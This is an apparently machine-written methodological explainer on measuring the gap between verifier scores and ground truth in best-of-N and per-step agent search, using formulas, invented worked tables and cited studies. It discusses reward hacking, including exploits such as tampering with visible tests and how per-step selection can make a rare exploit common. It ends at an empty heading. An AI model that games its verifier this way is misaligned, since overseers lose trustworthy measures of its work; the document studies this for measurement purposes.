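# How to measure the gap between verifier scores and ground truth as search budget and task length grow

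## What is measured, and three quantities that are easily confused

A language model gives different answers when sampled repeatedly, so a simple way to get better work from it without retraining is to draw several candidates and keep the best. This is usually called best-of-N sampling. A verifier scores the candidates to identify the best one, and it can be a test suite, a simulator, a learned reward model (a network that predicts how good an output is), or a second language model acting as judge. Verifiers make errors, and taking the top score out of many candidates favours those the verifier happened to overrate, so the winner's score tends to exceed its quality. The problem is to measure this gap and how it changes as the search gets wider and the task gets longer.

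### A coding agent as the running example

Suppose a coding agent has a bug report and a repository. At each step, the agent proposes N possible next actions, such as opening a file, editing a function or running the existing tests. A verifier scores all N, and the agent executes only the top-scoring one. The result is added to the agent's history, and the process repeats for H steps until the agent submits a patch. The patch then passes or fails tests that neither the agent nor the verifier has seen. N is the search budget, and H, the horizon, is the length of the task in steps.

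Working systems look much like this. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) ran such an agent on the 500 software issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with three candidates at every step. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used four and eight candidates on 89 tasks in a computer terminal.

If the verifier assigns each patch a probability of being correct, then the verifier score V(N,H) is the average probability it assigns to the submissions that the search selected, over tasks of length H. The gold score G(N,H) is the share of those submissions that pass the hidden tests. The gap is V(N,H) − G(N,H).

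The verifier score and the ground-truth score have to describe the same selected outputs. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a robot study. A policy proposes N short movements, a simulator with deliberate errors scores them, and the robot carries out the highest-scoring one. An error-free copy of the simulator then scores that movement by the same formula.

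V comes from the submission, not from an average over the steps, for a reason Zou and colleagues show algebraically. A score for an intermediate action estimates the probability that the run eventually succeeds if the agent takes that action and then continues *as it ordinarily would*. Nobody observes that probability during a run. If the search keeps selecting at later steps, the agent does not continue as it ordinarily would, so even a perfectly accurate score at step 3 need not match the final pass rate.

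### When the two scores can be subtracted

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies this subtraction to 30 programming tasks, and its design shows what the subtraction needs. The visible and hidden test suites both yield pass rates from 0 to 1. The hidden tests check only what the specification requires, because otherwise an honest solution could show a gap. Each task also has a reference program that passes both suites, which shows that a gap of zero is attainable.

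A gap can also exist before any search. At N = 1 the verifier has chosen nothing, so any gap between V and G is miscalibration. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, handle the same problem in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that score better on a small test set. They call the selection score minus held-out accuracy "inflation", and they call the change in inflation since the start the "overstatement" of a gain. The same correction works for the coding agent. Subtracting the gap at N = 1 from the gap at N, for the same H, leaves the part that selection added.

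Many verifiers do not output a number that can be subtracted from a pass rate. Hong, Pesaranghader and Yun (2026), in *Hindsight Unlocks Robot Test-Time Compute*, train a grasping verifier on standardised log-odds, which rank candidates well enough but are not on the same scale as a success rate. Bhandari and colleagues' selector reads all N candidates together and returns the position of the best one in the list, so V does not exist unless the experimenter asks for a score separately.

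Even when the units are arbitrary, the direction in which each score moves is meaningful. Khattar and colleagues' clearest case of trouble is one where the verifier's score of the selected action rises between two values of N while the clean score stays level or falls. Checking for this requires only an ordering on each scale. The sizes of gaps are harder to compare. At N = 75, they found a gap of 0.170 when the verifier's predicted object positions were noisy, and gaps of 0.0061 and 0.0054 when its simulated arm responded too weakly or too strongly, respectively. They warn against comparing these gaps because the scores vary far more under position noise. The outcomes support this warning, since the gap under position noise was roughly thirty times as large as the other two, but safe task completion was 44.5%, compared with 48.7% for the weak response and 47.8% for the strong one.

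### Overstatement, shortfall and decline

Write G\*(N,H) for the gold score that a perfect selector would reach with the same search budget. Three different things can then go wrong:

- Overstatement is V − G. The score promises more than the patch delivers.
- Selection shortfall is G\* − G. Better candidates were there and the verifier passed them over.
- Absolute decline means that G itself falls as N grows. More search makes the work worse.

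The figures below are invented, for the coding agent at H = 40.

| N | V | G | G\* | Overstatement | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Here overstatement grows at every row, and yet each widening of the search solves more tasks. Now keep V and G\* exactly as they were and change only how the selected patches fare on the hidden tests:

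| N | V | G | G\* | Overstatement | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 64 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.36 |

In the second table, G peaks at four candidates, and at 64 the agent does worse than with no selection. A team that logged only V would see the same progress in both tables. The gap also grows in both, so a growing gap doesn't distinguish them. G falls only when the gap grows by more than V does. Between N = 4 and N = 16 in the second table, for example, V rises by 0.12 and the gap by 0.15.

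Shortfall and overstatement can also come apart completely. Hong and colleagues split the benefit of selection into two terms, which in the present notation read

G(N) − G(1) = [G\*(N) − G(1)] − [G\*(N) − G(N)].

The first bracket is the opportunity that the candidates offer, and the second is the shortfall. V does not appear in either bracket. A verifier that adds 0.2 to every true value has an overstatement of 0.2 but no shortfall, because the ranking is unchanged. If a verifier instead gives every candidate the same, correct average score, it has no overstatement, but its shortfall equals the whole opportunity. G drops below its value at N = 1 only when the shortfall exceeds the opportunity.

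In Hong and colleagues' tests on 195 grasping scenes, a randomly chosen movement succeeded 47.5% of the time. A tree-based verifier trained on recordings of past attempts raised success to 57.5%, 63.9%, 66.9% and 68.8% with 2, 4, 8 and 16 candidates. Near-perfect selection among 16 reached 85.4%, so this verifier had a shortfall of about 17 points while G was still rising. The success rate of a neural verifier trained directly on a small set of success labels peaked with two candidates and then fell to 43.7%, below random choice.

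Khattar and colleagues' data contain a stranger mixture. Over all 60 of their cases and three kinds of verifier error, safe completion rose from 43.8% at N = 1 to 47.0% at N = 75, against 49.8% with a perfect verifier. That is a modest gain with a modest shortfall. In one task, placing a frying pan, the predicted reward rose from 0.119 to 0.196 between N = 5 and N = 75 while the clean reward of the same actions slipped from 0.004 to −0.001. The decline is tiny and hardly shows in completion, which was near zero throughout. The shortfall is enormous, because the perfect verifier completed the task every time. (They picked this task because it shows the effect strongly, and each point rests on ten episodes.)

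Papers use "reward hacking" and "gap" for different quantities. Zhao and colleagues' "reward hacking gap" is overstatement. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a true reward that rises and then declines as the characteristic sign of "reward hacking", and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the term to the same pattern in accuracy on school mathematics problems. In *Verification Trap*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a "Gap@64" that is selection shortfall, the share of tasks with at least one correct program among 64 minus the share where the selected program is correct. In one of their settings, where the task description included a misleading sentence, the first sample was correct on 69.4% of tasks, the selected program on 72.0%, and at least one program in the pool on 84.0%. The gap is 12 points even though selection still helps a little,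 and these figures don't show how high the verifier's scores were.

If the gold label is a fixed pass or fail on finished outputs, G\* is coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate. If the gold label is noisy, picking the candidate with the best gold score and reporting that same score overestimates G\*, just as selecting by verifier score inflates the verifier score. The shortfall then looks too large. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026), a study of automatic prompt-writing, avoids this by picking the best candidate on one half of the test data and scoring it on the other half. It measured a shortfall of −0.001, which is effectively zero. Hong and colleagues take a similar precaution for their 85.4% figure, choosing with two executions of each movement and scoring on a third.

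### Selecting at every step or once at the end

The coding agent above uses per-step selection. The alternative is whole-run selection, where the agent completes N separate runs and the verifier picks one. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) applies both methods to the same agent, with three candidates and the same judging model. In per-step selection, the judge compares three proposed actions given the history so far, and only the winner enters that history. In whole-run selection, the judge compares the final answers, patches or complete records from three finished runs.

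Whole-run selection involves one choice per task and does not change the behaviour within each run, whereas per-step selection involves H choices, one per step, each of which changes what the agent sees next.

Whether the verifier selects among whole runs or single steps affects what one can measure. After whole-run selection, all N runs are complete, so the hidden tests can grade every one of them and G\* is coverage. Zou and colleagues report 75.5% of tasks solved with no verifier, 75.9% when a model picked among three runs, and 82.2% under perfect selection, so the model gained only 0.4 of the 6.7 points available. Under per-step selection, N − 1 of the actions at each step never run, so finding G\* for the coding agent would require branching from every candidate action and running each branch to the end. Khattar and colleagues can approximate G\* because a simulator can restore an earlier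 state, but even their perfect verifier is perfect only for the score over the next five control steps.

Per-step selection also shortens runs. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiments, the larger of two agents averaged 69.5 turns without selection. With the stronger of the two selectors, it averaged 41.0 turns with four candidates and 33.9 with eight. If H were defined as the number of steps actually taken, raising N would lower H. So H has to be a property of the task, for instance the number of steps the agent needs at N = 1, with the realised number reported beside it.

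### Why one axis is not enough

An experiment that varies N for a single choice measures only how the verifier's errors on that choice change with N. Suppose the verifier backs a harmful action 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, about a third of 40-step runs will contain at least one. After such an error, the agent might notice a failing test and undo the edit, or the edit might lead into a part of the code where the verifier is wrong more often. The single-choice experiment doesn't measure how often either happens.

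Bhandari and colleagues' theory locates the difficulty. They prove that per-step selection does at least as well as the plain agent if

E[A(s,a)] ≥ 0,

where A(s,a) is how much better action a is than the plain agent's average action in situation s. The average runs over the situations that the agent reaches *while selecting among N candidates*. Situations from ordinary runs are the wrong sample, and each N has its own. Khattar and colleagues' data may contain a trace of this. In two groups of tasks the verifier's own score for the selected action fell between N = 30 and N = 75. In a fixed situation the expected maximum of more draws cannot fall, but these averages cover whatever situations the robot reached at each N.

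Varying only the length is also not enough, because it cannot show whether wider search at each step makes length more damaging. Hidden-test benchmarks such as Zhao and colleagues' have this limit, although they do show larger gaps on larger programs. Khattar and colleagues come closest to the full question. With up to 40 choices per episode and N from 1 to 75, they find that episodes with repeated unsafe choices that the verifier missed become more common as N grows, but they did not vary the length of the task. It remains an open question whether the part of the gap that selection adds, gap(N,H) − gap(1,H), depends on H. Answering it requires measurements at several values of both N and H.

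### Why the weights stay fixed

A verifier often also supplies the reward in training. Training then reinforces whatever scored well (Rogero, 2026, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*), which changes the generator. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the model outpacing its verifier as training proceeds. A plot of reward against training steps therefore reflects both changes in the generator and errors in the verifier.

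With frozen weights, the candidates at any point in a run come from one fixed distribution, so a larger N can only turn up exploits that the agent already produces occasionally. If an exploit appears in one of every thousand samples, a pool of 64 contains it about 6% of the time. Training could make the agent produce the same exploit regularly.

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (Hou, 2026) tested one faulty verifier in both selection and training, using a small language model and school mathematics problems. The verifier was an answer checker with a known share of its verdicts flipped. With 10% flipped, selection among 32 answers kept 57% of the improvement that a perfect checker allowed, while two training runs kept 91% and 106%. Hou argues that training averages the noise over many samples, whereas selection takes the single highest score and so tends to pick answers the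 checker has wrongly scored high. Flipping a share ε of verdicts also turns a true reward r into (1 − 2ε)r + ε on average, and this training method's normalisation cancels that rescaling.

The comparison is limited because the 100% mark comes from a single training run with a perfect checker, and because random flips do less harm than the systematic errors of a learned judge. Even so, a verifier that is good enough for training may still be a poor one for search. Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already needed different curves for selection and for training in their 2022 gold-reward-model experiments.

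## Predictions to write down before running anything

Predicting the curves for V and G before the experiment is a better test of whether the experimenter understands the verifier than explaining them afterwards, when it is easy to explain any shape. Most of the theory needs only a few inputs: how far apart correct and incorrect candidates score, how often the verifier passes wrong work, and how often a step goes wrong. A small labelled pilot at N = 1 can supply rough values for these.

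### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose that a verifier's score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise, and that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Among m candidates of equal quality, the winner is simply the one with the luckiest noise. To estimate how lucky, look for the level t that one noise term in the pool exceeds on average. The upper tail of a normal distribution shrinks roughly like exp(−t²/2σ²), so

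m · exp(−t²/2σ²) ≈ 1, which gives t ≈ σ√(2 log m),

with natural logarithms here and below. The winner's score is therefore too high by about σ√(2 log m). This bias never stops growing, but it grows slowly. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by about 40%.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, turn this into a limit on search. They study beam search, which keeps the k best partial solutions at every step, extends each of them in k ways, and scores the resulting n = k² candidates. Their model assumes independent normal noise of the same size for every candidate. It also assumes exactly one correct candidate, whose quality exceeds that of the n − 1 wrong ones by Δ. The correct candidate gets a single draw of noise, so its expected score carries no bonus, while the best of the wrong ones gets a bonus of about σ√(2 log(n − 1)). Setting the bonus equal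 to Δ and solving for n gives their largest useful pool:

n̂ = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²).

Because of the exponential, a slightly better scorer allows a much larger pool. At Δ = σ, n̂ is below 3, but it rises to about 8 at Δ = 2σ and about 91 at Δ = 3σ.

The square-root approximation overstates the bonus in small pools. For 15 wrong candidates it gives 2.3σ, but the exact average is 1.7σ. At Δ = 2.33σ the formula gives n̂ = 16, and using the exact averages would raise it to about 60.

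The pool size n̂ is where the best wrong candidate's expected score catches up with the correct one's, which is not the same as the point where selection does more harm than good. Under the same assumptions, with Δ = 2.33σ and 16 candidates, the correct candidate gets the top score about 70% of the time, while a random pick would find it 6% of the time. Every added candidate in this model is wrong, so each one lowers the chance of a correct pick from the start, with no special change at n̂. Dalal and colleagues call their limit a lower bound on the safe width, which is the reading to use in a forecast. They also expect larger pools to do worse, but the derivation doesn't establish that.

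Their experiment changed the scorer and held everything else fixed. Three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered the 5,975 questions of MR-BEN, a benchmark covering ten subjects from mathematics to medicine, at beam widths from 1 to 4. One scorer used perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under the model itself, and gave more probable text a higher score. The other was a process reward model, a network trained to judge whether each step of a solution is correct.

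| Model | Perplexity, k = 1 | Perplexity, k = 4 | Process reward model, k = 1 | Process reward model, k = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | 75.1% |
| Llama | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | 65.4% |
| Mistral | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | 51.2% |

The scorers differ as the theory predicts, but this is a weaker test of the formula because Dalal and colleagues never measured Δ or σ. They inferred from the flat and falling curves that n̂ must be about 2 for perplexity, and from the rising curves that it must be at least 16 for the process reward model. Any turning point for the process reward model lies beyond the widths they could test. The declines are also uncertain, since Llama's loss of 5.4 points is about one and a half standard errors.

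Their logs from one subject, biology, support the mechanism more directly. In 44% of 2,770 selections by perplexity, the top two scores differed by less than 0.1, so a little noise could change the selection. They also list questions where the wide search replaced a right answer with a wrong one that scored higher. These examples are weaker evidence, since a wider search tends to find higher scores whether or not the answers are right.

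For n̂ to be a forecast, the experimenter has to measure Δ/σ from the scores of labelled candidates before widening the search. The measurement should compare candidates for the same task. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, examined a language model that scores patches for SWE-bench Verified. A correct patch outscored an incorrect one 79% of the time when the two could come from any issues, and 75% of the time when they came from the same issue. The first figure is higher because patches for easy issues generally score higher, which doesn't help to choose among patches for one issue.

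### When correct candidates multiply too

The assumption of a single correct candidate does most of the work in n̂. If 30% of samples are correct, a pool of 100 contains about 30 correct ones, and the best of these gets a bonus as well. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, therefore treat selection as a contest between the highest-scoring correct candidate and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If both groups have normally distributed scores, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w, the two top scores grow roughly as

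μ_c + σ_c√(2 log n) and μ_w + σ_w√(2 log n).

With equal spreads and a higher mean for correct candidates, the correct side stays ahead and accuracy tends to 100%. There is no largest useful pool at all. If the correct candidates have the higher mean but the incorrect ones have the wider spread, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls. The two top scores cross near

n\* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²).

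Small differences in spread move this point enormously. With a difference of 1 between the means and σ_w = 1, n\* is about 23 if σ_c is 0.6 and about 270,000 if σ_c is 0.8. (When the correct candidates have the lower mean, accuracy falls at first, and it recovers only if they have the wider spread.)

To check which case real verifiers resemble, Yano and colleagues used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairings of a problem with a language model. Correct responses had the higher mean score, and incorrect ones often had the larger variance, a combination that predicts a rise followed by a fall. Their formula for n\* omits the share of correct samples and locates the crossing only roughly. They propose a version that needs no labels, which fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores and assumes that the one with the higher mean belongs to the correct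 answers. An experimenter with a labelled pilot doesn't need that assumption.

Neither formula can predict the effect of an exploit that the pilot never sampled. Tampering with the visible tests, for example, might earn a perfect score yet be too rare to appear in a small pilot. Iyengar shows that as N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. In Iyengar's data, the accuracy of top-scoring answers varied widely between subjects. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but about 43% of the time on GPQA, a set of science questions. On GPQA, accepting or rejecting answers with a single call to a judging model did better (46% to 49%).

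In many tasks, quality is a matter of degree rather than two classes. Suppose quality varies normally among candidates, with standard deviation σ_q. Then at every N, a fraction σ_q²/(σ_q² + σ²) of the rise in V is real improvement and the rest is overstatement. With equal variances, half of the rise is real. In this model the gap widens steadily, but G never falls. It is almost safe to predict a widening gap for any noisy verifier, but harder to predict whether G will turn down.

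### Choosing among steps

A search that scores unfinished work can also fail because all the candidates at a step are bad. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, analyse greedy search, in which a process reward model scores N possible next steps and the search keeps only the highest-scoring one. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the right answer.

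If each candidate is viable with probability p, a pool of N candidates contains no viable one with probability (1 − p)^N. Widening the search lowers this probability quickly. At p = 0.5, it falls from 50% with one candidate to 6% with four and 0.002% with sixteen.

Even when viable candidates are present, the verifier may rank a non-viable one above them. Joo and Klabjan bound this risk from below by fixing a cutoff score and asking how often every viable candidate stays under it while at least one non-viable candidate gets over it. With a viable and b non-viable candidates and normal noise, the probability of a wrong choice is at least

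Φ(λ/σ)^a · [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^b].

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, λ sets the cutoff, and Γ is the largest advantage that any viable candidate has over a non-viable one before noise. More viable candidates shrink the left-hand factor, and more non-viable ones push the bracket towards 1. So widening the search to make a viable step available also adds chances for a false high score, especially when the generator is weak. Because this is a lower bound on failure, it can show that a search is unreliable but not that it is safe.

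### A verifier that only passes or fails

Test suites often return nothing but a pass or a fail, and then the arithmetic is simpler. For a given task, let p be the share of samples that are correct, τ the chance that a correct sample passes, and f the chance that an incorrect one does. Of all samples, a share τp is correct and passes, and a share f(1 − p) is wrong and passes. Hence

P(correct | pass) = τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

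N does not appear in this expression. Sampling again until something passes makes a pass more likely, but every pass comes from the same mixture of right and wrong answers. After the first one, further samples cannot improve the odds that the submission is correct. Write s for τp + f(1 − p), the chance that a single sample passes. If the system submits a random passing candidate and fails when there is none, Iyengar's exact formula for one generator is

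G(N) = P(correct | pass) · [1 − (1 − s)^N].

On a hard task with p = 5%, if a verifier passes 95% of correct samples and 5% of wrong ones, half of the samples it passes are wrong. G rises from 5% at N = 1 to 32% at N = 10 and levels off at 50%. If a pass counts as V = 1, V rises from 10% to 63% and then to 100%, so the gap grows from 5 points to 31 and then to 50. For such a verifier, the gap should widen up to a limit while G flattens without falling.

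Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, also argue that with unit tests, no sampling budget can lift accuracy above P(correct | pass). Yet they found that on programming problems the share of false positives rises with the number of attempts. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty, even though P(correct | pass) stays the same on each task. Suppose half the tasks are like the one above and half have p = 50%, where 95% of passes are correct. With one attempt, most passes come from the easy half, and 88% of all passes are correct. With 100 attempts, nearly every task has a pass, and the figure drops to 72.5%. Forecasts should therefore apply the formula to each task and then average the results.

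Asking more judges raises the limit only if it lowers the acceptance of wrong answers relative to right ones, because dividing the formula through by τ shows that only the ratio f/τ matters. Iyengar compared one judge call with a majority of nine, using eight judging models. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. The majority accepted 5% more wrong answers and 3% more right ones, so it gained nothing. On GPQA it accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more right ones, which added 4.8 points to verified success at N = 64. A forecast based on average judge error rates had put the gain at 10.0 points, because it ignored that the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

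### How errors add up over a long task

In the simplest model of task length, each step ruins the run with the same probability ε, independently of the other steps. A run of H steps is then clean with probability (1 − ε)^H. At H = 10, 90% of runs are clean if ε is 1%, and 82% if ε is 2%. At H = 100, those figures fall to 37% and 13%.

Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies this model to whole tasks, measuring their length by how long a human takes. If the risk of failure per minute is constant, an agent has a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It reaches 80% success only on tasks about a third that long. The half-life is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% per step and 34 steps at 2%.

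In this model, selection changes the per-step error rate ε. If ε(N) is the error rate with N candidates per step, then G(N,H) = (1 − ε(N))^H, and log G falls linearly with H for each N. Suppose four candidates cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. G then rises by 9 percentage points at H = 10 and by 23 at H = 100. Any harm from selection compounds too, so a verifier that slightly raises the error rate could look harmless on short tasks.

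The gap need not keep growing with H. Suppose 2% of steps go wrong, so G = 0.98^H, but V is 0.99^H, as if only 1% did. The gap is then 9 points at H = 10, peaks at 25 points near H = 69, and is below 1 point at H = 500, where both scores are close to zero. A shrinking gap on the longest tasks may only mean that almost none of them succeed.

These forecasts all depend heavily on the independence assumption. The figures below are worked examples, not measurements.

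| Assumption | H = 10 | H = 100 | H = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% error per step, no repair | 82% | 13% | under 0.1% |
| 2% error per step, and a 10% chance of repair at each later step | 88% | 83% | 83% |
| The same with repair, plus a 0.1% chance per step of an error beyond repair | 87% | 75% | 31% |
| No repair, half the tasks at 0.5% error per step and half at 3.5% | 83% | 32% | 0.3% |

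**Recovery.** An agent that undoes a bad edit may well still succeed. If each error persists until the agent repairs it, with probability r at each later step, the share of runs with no unrepaired error levels off at r/(r + ε). The search can also include repair. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes a model of verifier error in which backtracking (occasionally erasing generated text) provably limits how far errors amplify over a long generation. But selection might make repair less likely if the verifier gives higher scores to actions that look like progress than to actions that check or undo earlier work. A larger N could then lower r as well as ε, and a pilot that counts only new errors would miss the drop in r.

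**Irreversible actions.** Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution non-viable if no continuation of it reaches the right answer, so their analysis rules out recovery. The chance of staying viable to the end is therefore at most the average product of the steps' survival chances, and small risks compound. Even though their model assumes that scores get no noisier with depth, longer solutions can fail more often because they have more steps at which to fail. Beam search reduces this risk because a search that keeps w partial solutions drops every viable one only if at least w non-viable ones outscore them all.

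How much of this carries over to a coding agent depends on the actions it can take. It can usually undo a bad edit, but it can't restore a file it overwrote without a copy or take back an email it sent. The table's third row shows why irreversible actions should be counted separately in the pilot. Even if they occur in only one in a thousand steps, they eventually dominate the forecast for long tasks, because repair cannot offset them.

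If some tasks are harder than others, errors are correlated because they cluster in the hard tasks. More long runs then succeed than the average error rate suggests, and the failure rate seems to decline as tasks get longer, since the longer tasks that succeed are mostly easy ones. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that success curves with this pattern are equally compatible with a constant or even a rising risk of failure within each task. Ord's conclusion from later curve fits, that agents' risk of failure falls as a task goes on, therefore does not follow from the curves.

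Running the same task more than once helps tell the explanations apart. In the table's last row, 32% of runs succeed at H = 100. If all tasks were equally hard, two runs of the same task would both succeed 10% of the time. With the two kinds of task, both runs would succeed 18% of the time.

Scoring errors can also be correlated among the candidates at one step. If the agent has misread the bug report, all sixteen proposals may rest on the same mistake, and a verifier that overrates one is likely to overrate the rest. The formulas for n̂ and for greedy search ignore this because they assume independent noise. Joo and Klabjan address it with a search that keeps high-scoring partial solutions only if they are also dissimilar. Their search improved on ordinary search with the same process reward model by 17% to 35% on average, as one would expect if similar solutions share scoring errors.

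A more basic problem is that ε can depend on H, as it did in Zhao's experiments. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the short version was the first 24 steps of the long one. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when it continued to step 48. The accuracy of gpt-oss-20b on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 points when the task grew to 96. In a follow-up with Qwen, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the loss. An agent's history also gets longer as it works, although these models were writing out calculations and not using tools. A forecast for long tasks is therefore likely to be too optimistic if it uses an error rate measured on short ones.

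### How hard the search presses on the verifier

Per-step and whole-run selection can use the same number of samples but give the verifier very different amounts of influence. The usual measure of this influence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average, over selected outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely selection makes each one. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

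For best-of-n, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Ordinary sampling makes u uniform. The best of n draws lies below a given position only if all n draws do, which gives u the density n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the selected outputs gives

∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · log(n·u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this expression is an upper bound on the distance, which many papers had treated as exact. It is accurate when the same output rarely repeats in the pool. With only two equally likely outputs, one of them preferred, the true distance never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. Likewise, when an agent proposes the same command in twelve of its sixteen samples, the true distance is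 much smaller than the formula gives.

The distances at successive steps add up over a run, because the environment responds to a given action in the same way with or without selection. At N = 16 the bound is 1.84 nats per selection, so selecting at each of 50 steps allows up to about 92 nats. Choosing once among 16 complete runs of 50 steps samples the same 800 actions but allows only about 1.8 nats. Whole-run selection would need roughly 10^40 runs for its bound to reach 92 nats.

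*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) finds the same asymmetry in how much reward selection can gain. In a simple model where the reward is a sum over symbols, choosing among whole blocks needs exponentially more samples as blocks get longer, while choosing symbol by symbol removes that dependence. Published bounds for text generation also follow the arithmetic. In *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025), a method that selects among blocks of length 16 has a bound of 2.9 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen.

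For agents, the sum should include only the steps actually taken. In Bhandari and colleagues' terminal experiments, where selection shortened the runs, the bounds are 26 nats with four candidates and 41 with eight. Using the length of the unselected runs would have given 44 and 84.

How far selection moves the distribution limits how common a rare behaviour can become. If a behaviour ordinarily happens with probability q, selection has to move the distribution by at least log(1/q) nats to make it certain. For a behaviour that appears in one run in a million, that is 13.8 nats. Choosing once among 16 runs cannot move the distribution that far, but choosing 50 times among 16 actions might.

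Suppose, for example, that an exploit takes five particular actions in a row, each of which the agent proposes 5% of the time. An ordinary run completes it about three times in ten million, and about one in 200,000 pools of 16 runs contains it. Under per-step selection with 16 candidates, the required action is among the candidates 56% of the time at each step. If the verifier scores it highest whenever it appears, the agent completes the exploit in 5.5% of runs. The same calculation applies to a correct repair that takes five unlikely actions, which is why per-step search is attractive.

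The distance limits the possible harm but doesn't determine whether any will occur. Suppose half of the agent's ordinary runs succeed. One verifier picks a successful run whenever there is one, and a faulty verifier picks a failed run whenever there is one. Both move the distribution by at most 0.69 nats. With 16 runs to choose from, G goes to nearly 100% with the first verifier and nearly zero with the second. Because the distance is the same in both cases, gold labels are needed to distinguish them.

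## Building a verifier with known errors

Measuring G at large N takes many gold labels. For example, grading 256 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 256,000 judgements. An experimenter can avoid most of this work by treating an automatic scorer as the ground truth and making a worse verifier from it. The worse verifier can be a smaller model trained on the scorer's labels or a deliberately damaged copy of the scorer. Either way, getting the gold score of any output takes only one more call to a program.

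### A large reward model as the truth

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the version with a trained proxy, which several later studies copy. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, stood in for human judges. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model labeled the answer it scored higher as the better one. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then picked the best of n answers by proxy score and recorded that answer's gold score. They also shifted every model's scores so that unselected answers averaged zero, which removes the gap at n = 1.

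They plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary samples. Two formulas fitted the curves:

- Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Both formulas describe a gold reward that rises and then falls. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and is back to zero at d = α/β. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak for a new proxy.

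Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This was a real advance prediction, but the extrapolation is shorter than the range of n suggests, because d only rises from 2.4 to 3.2. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, so their work gives a formula for G but not for the gap.

Independent normal noise would never make G fall, so Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data, where the proxy's scores no longer track quality.

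The exact shape of the curves is less certain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, with GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence itself, but a quadratic in d, which is the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well.

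Divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Per-step and whole-run selection may differ in the same way, so α and β fitted to one shouldn't be used for the other.

### What the 2026 re-analysis changes

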